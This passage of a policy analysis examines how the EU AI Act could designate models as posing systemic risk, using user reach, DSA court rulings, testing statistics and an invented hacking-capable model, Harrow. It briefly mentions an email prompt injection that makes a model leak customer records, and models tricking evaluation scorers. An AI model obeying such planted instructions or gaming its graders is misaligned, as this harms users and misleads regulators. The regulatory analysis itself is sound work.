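No law yet bases a rebuttable presumption on autonomy, and a time horizon would make a poor trigger. If the limit were 8 hours, a model measured at 9 hours would fall below it, to 7.2 hours, after a correction as large as METR's in March. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting the limit as a fraction of a named reference model's horizon and having one body measure both models on the same tasks. It would still need to replace the tasks regularly and specify the scaffold.

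For a reasoned finding, the regulator should also exclude passes obtained by cheating from its controlled comparison with a reference model. It should run a weak model through the same scaffold as a check. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and showing that it has. This would answer a provider's objection that the budget was arbitrary and prevent the regulator from stopping where the two models happen to look alike. Evidence of the model's tendencies belongs in the part of the file that explains how the ability could lead to harm.

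Proving this in court would require an incident close to the Hugging Face break-in, with complete logs and a repeat of the attack under controlled conditions using tools that outsiders can obtain. The provider's best reply would be that a milder measure is enough. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after its own incidents. A provider that runs its model on its own servers could offer a similar restriction, but the provider of an open-weight model could not.

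## User reach as evidence

Reach is the number of people and businesses that use a model, either directly or through products built on it. A modest flaw in a widely used model can do more harm than a serious flaw in an obscure one. The expected number of harmful events a month is

E = n × u × r

where n is the number of users, u is how often each person uses the model in a month, and r is the share of uses that go wrong. Suppose people use a model 30 times a month, and one use in 10 million produces a dangerously wrong medical answer. With 10,000 users, that happens about once every three years. With 20 million users, it happens 60 times a month.

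Products built on the same model can also fail at the same time. If 10,000 businesses run customer service on the model, and someone discovers that a hidden instruction in an email makes it reveal customer records, the same attack may work on many of those businesses that day.

The formula does not work for rare, deliberate acts because it treats every use as equally likely to go wrong. Someone who wants to build a weapon will look for the most useful model available and needs to succeed only once. The drug-design model that proposed the nerve agent VX in under six hours ran on a single company's server. A model with ten users can therefore be extremely dangerous if one of them intends harm. A larger user base is more likely to include such a person already, but anyone can start using a public model tomorrow, so the current number of users is a poor guide to this kind of risk.

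### The presumption at 10,000 business users

Two of the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act concern reach. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has been "made available" to at least 10,000 registered businesses based in the EU. The other criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

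EU law uses similar counts for online services, but with different effects.

| Law | Who counts | Line | Effect of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | People who use or see the service in a month, registered or not | 45 million | The Commission must designate the service |
| Digital Markets Act | Monthly active end users and yearly active business users | 45 million and 10,000 | Part of a presumption that the company is a gatekeeper |
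| AI Act, business users | Registered business users | 10,000 | A presumption of high market impact |
| AI Act, end-users | Registered end-users | None | One criterion among seven |

The 10,000 threshold is low. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so fewer than one in 3,000 need to be registered to reach it. Prighter's *Gatekeepers* shows that the Digital Markets Act counts only businesses that were active during the year. The AI Act appears to count even a business that signed up for a free trial and never came back.

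Under the presumption, the Commission does not need a market study on one criterion. To designate the model as posing systemic risk, it must still show that the model is general-purpose, assess the other criteria, and find that the model's impact is equivalent to that of high-capability models. If those models typically have several hundred thousand business users, a model with 12,000 triggers the presumption, but its impact is not obviously equivalent. The provider can also try to rebut the presumption, for example with records showing that most of its registered businesses are inactive. The annex does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

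Recital 111 suggests that reach alone could justify designation. Under Article 3(65), however, a risk counts as systemic only if it is particular to models with high-impact capabilities, and the article mentions reach only as one way such a risk can affect the market. A provider could argue that a popular model of ordinary ability has no high-impact capabilities and therefore cannot pose systemic risk. The Commission would reply that Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact", and that the words "or an impact" would be pointless if only capabilities mattered. The provider has the stronger argument on the definition, because the definition is binding and the recital is not. No court has settled the question, so the Commission would take a considerable risk by designating a model on reach alone.

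### The Joint Research Centre's study

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for using reach. It is one of the outside studies that the JRC published to inform the Act's implementation, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing into a chatbot or sending it requests from their own software. It excludes people who only read an AI-written article, because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

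Röttger and colleagues are concerned about harm from bias. A model that tends to argue against regulating AI when asked may sway a few users, and one that repeats gender stereotypes in creative writing may reinforce them slightly. Each conversation has little effect, but millions of them could shift public opinion. This could happen even if the model is not especially capable and nobody misuses it.

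Röttger and colleagues conclude that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but that harm from reach is almost certainly occurring already, because people use these models so widely. By contrast, evidence of dangerous capability usually concerns a severe harm that may never happen.

This difference affects whether designation would help. Röttger and colleagues compared the risks from reach with the third draft of the EU's code of practice, which sets out how providers can meet their duties. That draft's four main risks all came from advanced capabilities, and bias was a secondary consideration. Some duties, such as securing the model's weights against theft, do almost nothing about bias. A provider designated for its reach could fairly argue that these duties are disproportionate, especially if it has already published the weights. Other duties could help, since a provider that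 must document its risk assessments can include tests for bias.

Röttger and colleagues propose that every organization serving a model to many people, including resellers, should report each month how many EU users it had. The regulator would add up the reported users for each model. They expect a plausible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, covering hundreds of organizations. Reach would become relevant to systemic risk only when a model had millions of users. Because nobody knows the current totals, they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting exact thresholds. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

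They rejected surveys because people may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model or version answers them. The AI Act regulates the model, and a survey of chatbot users would usually measure use of the chatbot instead.

### Counting the users of one model

Suppose a provider trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold. It offers the model in its own app, sells access to businesses directly and through two cloud resellers, and publishes the weights for download. In one month, the EU records show:

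| Route | What the records count | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's app, signed in | Accounts | 3.0 million |
| Provider's app, not signed in | Internet addresses | 0.9 million |
| Other companies' products | Users those companies report | 2.1 million |
| Downloads | Times someone fetched the file | 400,000 |

The first three figures add up to 6.0 million, but some people appear more than once. If each account belongs to one person, the number of people on these routes is at least 3.0 million, the size of the largest group, and at most 6.0 million. Suppose a third of the people using other companies' products also have an account in the provider's app, and the 0.9 million addresses belong to 600,000 people, half of whom have accounts. If nobody else appears twice, the total is about 4.7 million.

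Röttger and colleagues consider double counting negligible overall, which is reasonable when a count is far from the line. In this example, the duplicates would decide the outcome if the line were 5 million, but not if it were 2 million or 10 million. The definition of a user matters just as much. The study suggests ignoring people who send only one request in a month. If a million of the app's accounts did that, its user count would fall from 3.0 million to 2.0 million.

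Leaving out other companies' products would cause a much larger error. The provider and its resellers see only the businesses that buy access, so a shopping site with 500,000 customers looks like one user. Röttger and colleagues therefore want the companies that run such products to report their users too.

The business count is harder, because it triggers a presumption. The provider has 6,000 business accounts in the EU, and the resellers have 5,000 and 3,000 that use the model, which makes 14,000. But 3,000 businesses have accounts with two of the three sellers, and another 750 have accounts with all three. Counting each business once leaves

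14,000 − 3,000 − (2 × 750) = 9,500

The presumption applies if accounts are counted (14,000) but not if businesses are (9,500). If another 800 businesses run downloaded copies on their own servers, the number of businesses using the model rises to 10,300, but those 800 never registered with anyone. The resellers may list the model in a catalogue open to 60,000 business customers. If "made available" means that a customer could select the model, the presumption applies from the day the model is listed, even if nobody tries it.

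An annex to the Digital Markets Act addresses some of these problems by requiring the company to avoid counting too many or too few users and to explain its method, according to Prighter's *Annex D*. Data from signed-in users carries the lowest risk of duplication, according to Prighter's *Annex B*. The AI Act has no such rules. A provider cannot remove duplicates from its resellers' records without seeing their customer lists, so the Commission should collect the lists itself, if it can, before relying on a count close to 10,000.

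Companies can also limit their number of business users to stay below a threshold. In April 2025 the Commission removed Meta's Marketplace from the Digital Markets Act's list because it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, after Meta removed business users from the service. A model provider could similarly stop accepting business customers at 9,900. The Commission could still find that the model has a high market impact, but it would have to prove this.

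### Downloads and irreversible release

A model's download count can greatly overstate or understate how many people use it. If a company has 200 servers that restart daily and download the model each time, they generate 6,000 downloads in a month. A hosting company that downloads the model once may serve a million people. The count also misses copies that users share among themselves and modified versions that other developers publish under new names. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads, along with "likes", news coverage and search volume, because these figures cannot show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month. They also cannot show when use falls below a threshold, and some are easy to inflate.

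Downloads are better evidence that a model is beyond its provider's control. The provider of an open-weight model can delete its download page, but the copies on other people's computers keep working, and others can publish them again. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. With a closed model, the provider can withdraw it or block a user within minutes.

Evidence of reach comes late for open-weight models because users can be counted only after release. The presumption also requires that a model "has been made available", so it cannot arise earlier. A monthly count for a model released on 1 March would not be complete until April, and the Commission would then have to hear the provider and write its decision. By that point, anyone who wanted the model for an attack could have a permanent copy.

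The European Commission's text of Recital 111 offers a partial solution to this. It allows thresholds and assessment tools to take into account how a model "will be placed on the market" and how many users it "may affect". The Commission could use the popularity of a provider's previous model to decide which upcoming model to examine first. A forecast of popularity would not show whether a model has dangerous skills, so the most important tests of an open-weight model have to happen before its weights are public.

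Late evidence is less of a problem for bias, because the harm builds up over months and designation can still prevent some of it. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can switch to a corrected version.

### The 45-million line in court

The EU already designates online services based on user numbers under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on illegal content and other online harms. The Commission must designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Designated services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and pay for independent audits.

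Zalando, a German online fashion shop, was the first company to lose a court case over the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users. It sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part counts as a platform under the DSA. Zalando published a figure of 83.341 million monthly users. It then argued that the platform had only 37% of those users, or 30.836 million, because outside sellers accounted for 37% of the value of its sales. The Commission used the full figure.

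The General Court upheld Zalando's designation in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's (CJEU) digest of the ruling, a person who sees the outside sellers' information counts as a user, even without buying anything. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen that information, so the Commission was entitled to presume that all of them had. Zalando couldn't separate them because it shared a single product page with any outside seller offering the same item, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size (CJEU, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025).

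When an app switches between a small model and a larger one, the small model's share of requests can understate its share of users. Suppose the app has 10 million users, each sends 20 requests a month, and the small model answers a random 30% of them. The chance that a given user gets no answers from the small model in a month is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%, so nearly all 10 million use it, not the 3 million that the provider might claim. A provider that wants to claim a lower figure would need logs showing which model answered each user's requests.

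The General Court also accepted overcounting but not undercounting. Under the DSA, companies may count some people twice or include automated visitors if they can't avoid it without tracking people, but they may not leave out users who refuse cookies. Garot explains in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients"* that the judges accepted overcounting because designation depends on whether the count crosses the threshold, not on the exact number. This works well for Zalando, whose count was almost twice the threshold. It would be much less fair to a model provider with 9,500 business users and 14,000 accounts, and the AI Act contains no rule that permits overcounting.

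Amazon did not dispute that it had more than 45 million users, which it had published itself, but argued that the threshold was unlawful. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (General Court, November 2025), it argued, among other things, that online shops cannot pose systemic risk because they are not interconnected the way banks are. The judges replied that the DSA is concerned with risks to society that could affect a significant part of the population. Amazon also claimed that dangerous products would not spread faster on a large platform, but offered no evidence. The judges noted that more users means more people who can obtain such products.

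Both companies wanted the EU to consider the nature of each service as well as its size. The General Court accepted that a case-by-case approach would have been slower and costlier, and therefore less effective. On equal treatment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon's action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025) reports that distinguishing platforms by user numbers was neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate.

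These rulings support the EU's legislature more than they support the Commission. The judges gave lawmakers broad discretion to set a simple numerical threshold, and the DSA left the Commission little to decide. In the AI Act, lawmakers chose the case-by-case assessment that Zalando and Amazon had wanted. The Commission cannot skip that assessment on the grounds that a user count would be quicker. A model provider could ask the Commission to weigh its safeguards in the overall assessment, whereas Zalando's careful selection of its sellers made no difference under the DSA.

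The burden of proof also worked differently. DSA services must publish their user numbers every six months, so the Commission mostly had to compare a company's own figure with 45 million. A company that could not break its figure down bore the consequences. The AI Act does not require model providers to publish user numbers, so if a provider has never counted its users, the Commission has to obtain the figures before it can presume anything.

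Both cases are still under appeal. Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*), and Amazon's appeal was reported in February (Tar, 2026, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*). In separate cases, the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in individual decisions rather than in a general legal act. The court kept the fees in place temporarily and gave the Commission a year to adopt such an act. The Commission has appealed. A model provider could make the same argument if the Commission first set out a counting method in the decision designating its model, although those rulings interpret the DSA and would not bind the Commission under the AI Act.

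### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA, its first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The decision rested on OpenAI's own figure of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

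ChatGPT's search feature had passed the user threshold long before the Commission designated it. According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), OpenAI disclosed 120.4 million users of the feature in October 2025, but it was unclear whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. The Commission designated it ten months later. For a small AI model, too, the number of users may be easy to establish, and the dispute will be over how to classify what they are using.

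The ChatGPT figure also shows how little a service's popularity reveals about a model. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the 159.1 million includes only people who use ChatGPT's search function, who are just part of its user base. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), the figure covers the six months to March 2026, and the stricter duties start in January 2027. That delay is tolerable for a service that OpenAI still runs and can change, but it would be far too long for downloadable weights.

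### How far a user count supports designation

Reach is the easiest signal to prove, because a provider can hardly dispute its own records, but it is the weakest evidence of catastrophic danger. Where the standard is reason to suspect, a high user count can help the Commission choose which untested models to examine first. It does not identify a particular danger, so the scientific panel would need more evidence, such as complaints about the same failure from several countries, to issue an alert about a concrete risk.

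Reach is also the only one of the three main signals on which the AI Act already bases a presumption. But that presumption covers market impact, so a provider that accepts it concedes only that its model is widely used.

A reasoned finding by the Commission should combine the number of users with a measured flaw in the model. Suppose testers find that a model with 5 million EU users gives seriously false information about voting procedures in 2% of relevant conversations, and that one user in ten asks about voting before an election. If each of them asked once, about 10,000 people would receive false information. The provider could then challenge the error rate, the share of users who ask, or the claim that people act on the answers. If the Commission cited only the 5 million users, the provider could challenge only how they were counted, and a court would have no harm to assess. The combined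 evidence would support designation for impact, but it would not show that the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

When a government asks a court to block a model, wide use can count against the request. American judges deciding whether to issue an emergency order must weigh the public interest, and blocking a model that hospitals, schools and thousands of businesses depend on would do immediate damage. The government would have to show a danger serious enough to outweigh that damage, and it could not do so with a user count alone.

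## Weighing the signals in a worked case

Harrow is an invented language model, and all its figures are invented. A small European company trained it partly on the outputs of a much stronger model, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, under a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The company published the weights in September 2026. It also sells hosted access, and 4,000 EU businesses have registered for it. With a free third-party agent scaffold, Harrow hacks nearly as well as the best models on the market. Its scores in science, mathematics and general programming are average.

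### First suspicion

Harrow's launch announcement includes a hacking score close to those of models above the threshold, which is enough reason for the European Commission to open an inquiry. The compute figure is the easiest thing to check, and if the true total is above 10^25 FLOP, most of the inquiry would be unnecessary.

Harrow has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so by the six-operations rule its pre-training took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Later training added 2 × 10^23, and running the stronger model to produce training data added another 1 × 10^23. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a provider that generates its own non-public training data to count discarded outputs as well as those it kept. If Harrow's provider kept one output in ten and counted only those, the true total is 3.9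 × 10^24. The 30% error that the guidelines allow could raise this to about 5.1 × 10^24, about half the threshold.

The compute used to train the stronger model does not count toward Harrow's total. But if the provider had started from the weights of another company's model, it would have to add the compute used to train that model. The Commission should therefore ask for evidence that the provider trained Harrow from scratch.

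Harrow easily counts as general-purpose. It generates text, its training compute is 30 times the guidelines' figure of 10^23, and its average scores across many subjects show that it can perform a wide range of tasks.

The Commission can also rule out one of its two legal routes, which is to designate a model whose provider failed to notify it and fine the provider. Under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, only reaching the compute threshold or substantially modifying a model with high-impact capabilities triggers the duty to notify. Harrow's provider therefore broke no rule by not notifying the Commission. The Commission has to show equivalence under Annex XIII instead, and the stricter duties begin only when it informs the provider of its decision.

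### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that 2% of models below the threshold are dangerous, meaning that they hack about as well as the leading models above it. A screening test flags 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

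18 / (18 + 49) = 27%

The test is right about 95% of the time, but most of the models it flags are harmless because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones 49 to 1.

The Commission then gives the 67 flagged models another test that is just as accurate and completely independent. It flags 16.2 of the 18 dangerous models on average, and 2.45 of the 49 harmless ones:

16.2 / (16.2 + 2.45) = 87%

A clean result on the follow-up test would instead cut the chance from 27% to under 4%. The Commission would have to keep that result in the file, since courts expect complete evidence.

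The jump to 87% depends on the tests making unrelated mistakes. Suppose a harmless model that fooled the screening test is more likely than usual to fool the follow-up test as well:

| Chance that a false alarm repeats | Chance that a model flagged twice is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent tests) | 87% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 27% |

In the last row, a harmless model that was flagged once is as likely as a dangerous one to be flagged again, so the follow-up test adds nothing. Tests that share questions come close to this, because a model that has memorized a set of public hacking puzzles will do well on every test that draws on them. Distillation could make the memorization harder to spot, because Harrow may have picked up worked solutions from the stronger model even if Harrow's provider never collected the puzzles. Two tests will also be wrong about the same models if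 both use a scaffold that supplies most of the hacking skill or a scoring program that a model can trick.

However, varied methods can make results hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* makes this criticism of providers' biological risk evaluations, which differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. The Commission can avoid the problem by changing the tasks and testers between tests while giving Harrow and the reference model identical conditions within each test.

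The assumption that 2% of models below the threshold are dangerous is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody has measured it. If the share is only 0.5%, the probability that a model is dangerous is 8% after one positive test and 62% after two independent ones. If the share is 10%, those probabilities are 67% and 97%. The Commission might reasonably start with a higher figure for a model trained on a frontier model's outputs. But if it starts higher because of Harrow's impressive launch score, it should not also count that score as a positive test.

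### When acting is worthwhile

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of designating a harmless model, and M the cost of failing to designate a dangerous one. Designating costs (1 − p) × F on average and leaving the model alone costs p × M, so designation is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If M is nine times F, the line is 10%. One positive test puts Harrow at 27%, well above it.

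The legal standard of more likely than not requires a probability above 50%, as the formula does when the two mistakes are equally harmful. A court that applies this standard to equivalence will reject a designation at 27%, however much worse it would be to miss a dangerous model than to designate a safe one. The law has a good reason to keep this fixed standard, because no statute sets F or M. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. A regulator relying on the formula would choose its own values, and if it set M at more than 49 times F, the required probability would fall below 2% and the formula would favor designating every untested model.

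Testing is a different matter, because a mistaken test costs so little. Suppose F is €2 million and M is €18 million. With Harrow at 27%, the average costs are:

- leaving Harrow alone: 0.27 × €18 million, or about €4.8 million
- designating it at once: 0.73 × €2 million, or about €1.5 million
- running an independent follow-up test and designating only if it is positive: about €0.6 million, plus the cost of the test

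If the Commission could designate Harrow immediately, the follow-up test would be worth up to about €900,000. But the Commission probably cannot designate at 27%, so the realistic alternative to testing is to leave the model alone, and compared with that the test is worth up to €4.3 million. The regulator can therefore be right to test a model that it is not yet allowed to designate. Bommasani and colleagues likewise argued that evidence for AI policy should include simulations and adversarial testing as well as harm that has already happened.

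The Commission can download Harrow and test it without the provider's help. It also needs to know how the provider tested the model, and the European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to cooperate with it as necessary. Martino Lena points out that developers judge when to stop testing and need not disclose those judgments as decisions. The Commission should ask the provider directly how it decided when to stop, since a provider that stopped after one attempt per task knows little about what Harrow can do.

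### The draft file

The Commission orders 400 new, unpublished hacking tasks and announces in advance that it will accept a gap of up to 10 points. With the same public scaffold, Harrow solves 74% of the tasks and a leading model above the threshold solves 78%. The confidence interval for the gap falls just inside the 10-point margin. An older, much weaker model solves only 18% with that scaffold, so most of the skill comes from Harrow itself. Without the scaffold, Harrow solves 31% and the leading model 46%. On general tests, Harrow trails by 20 to 25 points.

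The file has to address all seven criteria in Annex XIII.

| Criterion | Harrow | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 30 billion | Against |
| (b) Data | 15 trillion tokens, plus worked solutions from a stronger model | Size is unremarkable; quality helps in hacking |
| (c) Compute | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Against |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text and code | Neutral |
| (e) Evaluations, autonomy and tools | Near the frontier in hacking with a scaffold, average elsewhere | Strongly for, in one field |
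| (f) Business users | 4,000 registered | No presumption of market impact; against |
| (g) End-users | None registered, because the provider sells only to businesses | Against |

Only one criterion clearly supports designation. The Commission could still designate the model, because the Act calls for an overall assessment, but it would have to explain why hacking ability outweighs everything else in the table.

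Its best argument is that the comparison should cover the abilities that the harm requires, since an attacker who uses Harrow to break into a hospital does not need it to explain chemistry well. Criterion (d) of Annex XIII gives this argument some support because it treats each type of input and output separately.

The protein model ESM3 is the closest real case of a model strong in a single field. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponization. They concluded that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, mainly because the Commission's guidelines tie general-purpose models to language. They propose that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3 as equivalent.

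Qureshi and colleagues' case against ESM3 is weaker than the one against Harrow. They acknowledge that their ratings of the seven steps are subjective and that no measurement backs them, whereas Harrow's file contains hundreds of solved tasks. Their compute figure is also doubtful. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, the only one anyone can download. That version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, for which the six-operations rule gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the larger figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable ESM3 is below even the 10^23 line for general-purpose models. The case against Harrow has neither problem, but it relies on the same idea, that being very good in one dangerous field can be enough.

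Showing that Harrow matches the best models at hacking may not be enough to designate it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads Article 51 as requiring a systemic risk, as the Act defines it, in addition to high-impact capabilities. The Commission should therefore describe how someone could download Harrow, connect it to the scaffold and use it to attack many poorly defended organizations, and should estimate a range for the damage. It does not need to show that such an attack is likely.

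### What the duties would cost and achieve

Designation would bring the testing, risk-reduction, reporting and security duties of Article 55. It would also end the exemption that normally spares providers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 withdraws this exemption from models with systemic risk. Suppose that Harrow's provider would spend €800,000 on testing in the first year, €500,000 on staff to assess risks and report incidents, and €200,000 on documentation, and would lose €500,000 in delayed sales. The total is the €2 million used for F.

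The duties would achieve very little for the copies of Harrow that people have already downloaded. Evaluation would show defenders what to expect. Incident reports would cover the hosted service but almost nothing that happens on other people's computers, and protecting the weights would be pointless because anyone can download them.

Designation could help with later versions of Harrow. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything the provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If the provider trains Harrow further and plans to publish an improved version in the spring, the duties would already apply to that version. The provider would have to test it and deal with its risks before releasing the weights, while safeguards and security can still help. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows how much later training alone can add.

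This coverage has gaps. A new pre-training run would produce a new model, and the Commission would have to start again. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute, which for Harrow is 10^24 FLOP. An outside company could train Harrow on hacking data with a hundredth of that and take on no provider duties.

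Because designation can now affect only later versions, failing to designate Harrow costs less than it would have before release. If that cost, M, falls from €18 million to €3 million, the probability needed to justify designation rises from 10% to 40%. At 27%, the Commission would hold off even under the cost formula, although another test would still be worth about €650,000. At 87%, it would designate Harrow under the formula.

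### The provider's replies

The provider's strongest legal argument is that Harrow is an ordinary model. The Act compares a model with "the most advanced" ones, and Harrow trails them by more than 20 points in most subjects. The Commission's argument is stronger because it compares the models in the field where the harm would arise, but no court has decided whether strength in one field is enough. To protect itself, the Commission should choose both the field and the comparison models before it sees the scores.

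The provider will also argue that the scaffold is dangerous and Harrow is not. The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The provider can say that it released a model and someone else built the system that hacks. This argument is weak because the scaffold was free and public, and the weaker model's 18% shows that the scaffold is not enough on its own.

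Harrow's low training compute counts in its provider's favor only as a starting point, because compute is a substitute for measuring ability and the Commission has measured Harrow's ability. The provider could argue that being far below the threshold should help its case, since under the guidelines the Commission will consider how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP when a provider above the threshold disputes its classification.

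The refusals the provider trained into Harrow will not help its case much either. In the Commission's view, safeguards are not a reason to exclude a model with high-impact capabilities from the category, though they count toward meeting the duties that follow. That view concerns providers contesting their classification after notification, but the Commission would surely apply it here too. Anyone who downloads Harrow can also remove the refusals.

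The provider has a much stronger argument on proportionality. It can argue that the weights are already public, that most of the €2 million would achieve nothing, and that the Commission should not impose duties for their own sake. The Commission can answer only that the duties would be useful for later versions. That answer is convincing if an improved version is due in the spring. But if the provider credibly commits to releasing no more versions built on Harrow, the designation would have almost no benefit, and a court might well find it disproportionate. The guidelines also call for measures proportionate to the risk, so the Commission could accept a lighter program from a small company.

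Other open-weight models may already hack as well as Harrow does. If several do, designating Harrow alone would barely inconvenience an attacker, and the provider should include those models' scores in its reply. The scores would weaken the argument that designation reduces harm, but they would not show that Harrow falls short of equivalence. The Commission could respond by opening inquiries into the other models.

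Finally, the provider can challenge the 87% figure. It might show that the screening test and the 400 new tasks used the same scoring program, and that Harrow tricked it in some of the runs. If half of all false alarms repeat for that reason, the figure drops to 40% and the finding no longer meets the legal standard. This reply is the easiest to check. The Commission should remove the suspect runs and score a sample by hand before it decides.

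If the results pass that check and a new version is on the way, the Commission can defend designating Harrow. The finding on hacking ability would be fairly safe in court. The reading of equivalence would be open to challenge, and the expected benefit would depend on what the provider does next.

### Changing one fact at a time

If Harrow were closed, the case for designation would be much stronger. The provider could watch for attacks, block accounts and protect the weights, so all four duties would have some effect. M would return to about €18 million and the line to 10%. Collecting the evidence would be harder because the Commission could not download the model. It would depend on the provider's cooperation or on an alert from the scientific panel, which would let it use its formal powers before designation. The provider could also offer to block the scaffold on its servers, which would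 lower the risk without changing what the model can do.

With 50,000 registered business users, Harrow would pass the 10,000-user threshold, and the Commission would have to presume a high impact on the EU market. Even if a third of the registrations were duplicates, about 33,000 businesses would remain, so arguments about duplicate accounts would hardly matter. Criterion (f) would then support a finding of equivalent impact in addition to the finding on capability, so the decision might survive even if a court rejected the argument about strength in one field. However, the number of users would add nothing to the evidence about hacking, and the Commission would need to explain separately how wide use could cause harm, such as one flaw exposing thousands of businesses at once.

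Without a scaffold, the case for designating Harrow would fail for now, because its 31% is 15 points below the leading model's 46%, well outside the margin. But this would not clear Harrow. Suppose a test without tools catches only half of dangerous models, while a test with tools catches 90%. A clean result would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 1% on the first test and to 0.2% on the second. The Commission should spend a few hundred euros building a scaffold from public tools and test Harrow again. If Harrow still lagged, the Commission could close the inquiry and reopen it if someone published a scaffold that made a large difference.

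### What each signal can prove alone

| Signal | What it proves | Usual error | Highest level of proof it reaches alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much computation went into the model | Misses better methods and abilities gained by distillation | Rebuttable presumption above 10^25 FLOP in the EU; nothing below it |
| Developer's published test score | That the model may match stronger ones in the tested subject | Memorized answers and selective reporting | Reason to suspect |
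| Controlled test against a named reference model | Whether the model matches the reference model in the tested field | Too few tasks, or too little effort to get the model's best performance | Reasoned finding on capability |
| Score with a public scaffold, without a weaker model for comparison | What a user can achieve with the model and free tools | Credits the model with skill that the scaffold supplies | Reason to suspect |
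| Time horizon | How long a task the model can finish unaided | Wide margins of error and unusually tidy tasks | Reason to suspect |
| Cheating rate | How the model behaves in a particular setting | Changes with the instructions and the detection method | Reason to suspect |
| Single incident | That the model, with the tools it had, did something once | Unknown number of runs and unknown outside help | Reason to suspect |
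| Registered business users | How widely businesses have taken up the model | Duplicate or inactive accounts; no information about danger | Rebuttable presumption of market impact only |
| Downloads | That copies are beyond the provider's control | Counts automated downloads and misses shared copies | Reason to suspect wide use; nothing about danger |

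## Alternatives to designating models one by one

Designating a model takes a lot of work. For Harrow, the European Commission had to find the model, write 400 new hacking tasks and defend an untested reading of the law, and it would have to start again if the provider trained a successor from scratch. A general rule saves much of that effort, because the regulator only has to show that a model fits the rule's description. Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold, extend it to models derived from larger ones, regulate large AI companies whatever models they train, or replace compute with a measure of ability.

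### A lower or moving threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers the Act gives it. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period to six. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about 2.4-fold in six months, so the new threshold would already be out of date when it took effect.

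The article's reasons for changing the threshold include algorithmic improvements, which favor lowering it, and more efficient hardware, which favors raising it.

A lower threshold would shift the burden of proof to providers. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the law would presume that Harrow, trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, had high-impact capabilities unless its provider proved otherwise. The Commission would still have to justify the number. EU judges gave the legislature wide discretion over the 45-million-user threshold for online platforms, but the Commission would be acting through a delegated act, which must stay within the limits of the law that authorizes it. The systemic-risk category is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, and a threshold that caught mostly ordinary models would be hard to reconcile with that purpose.

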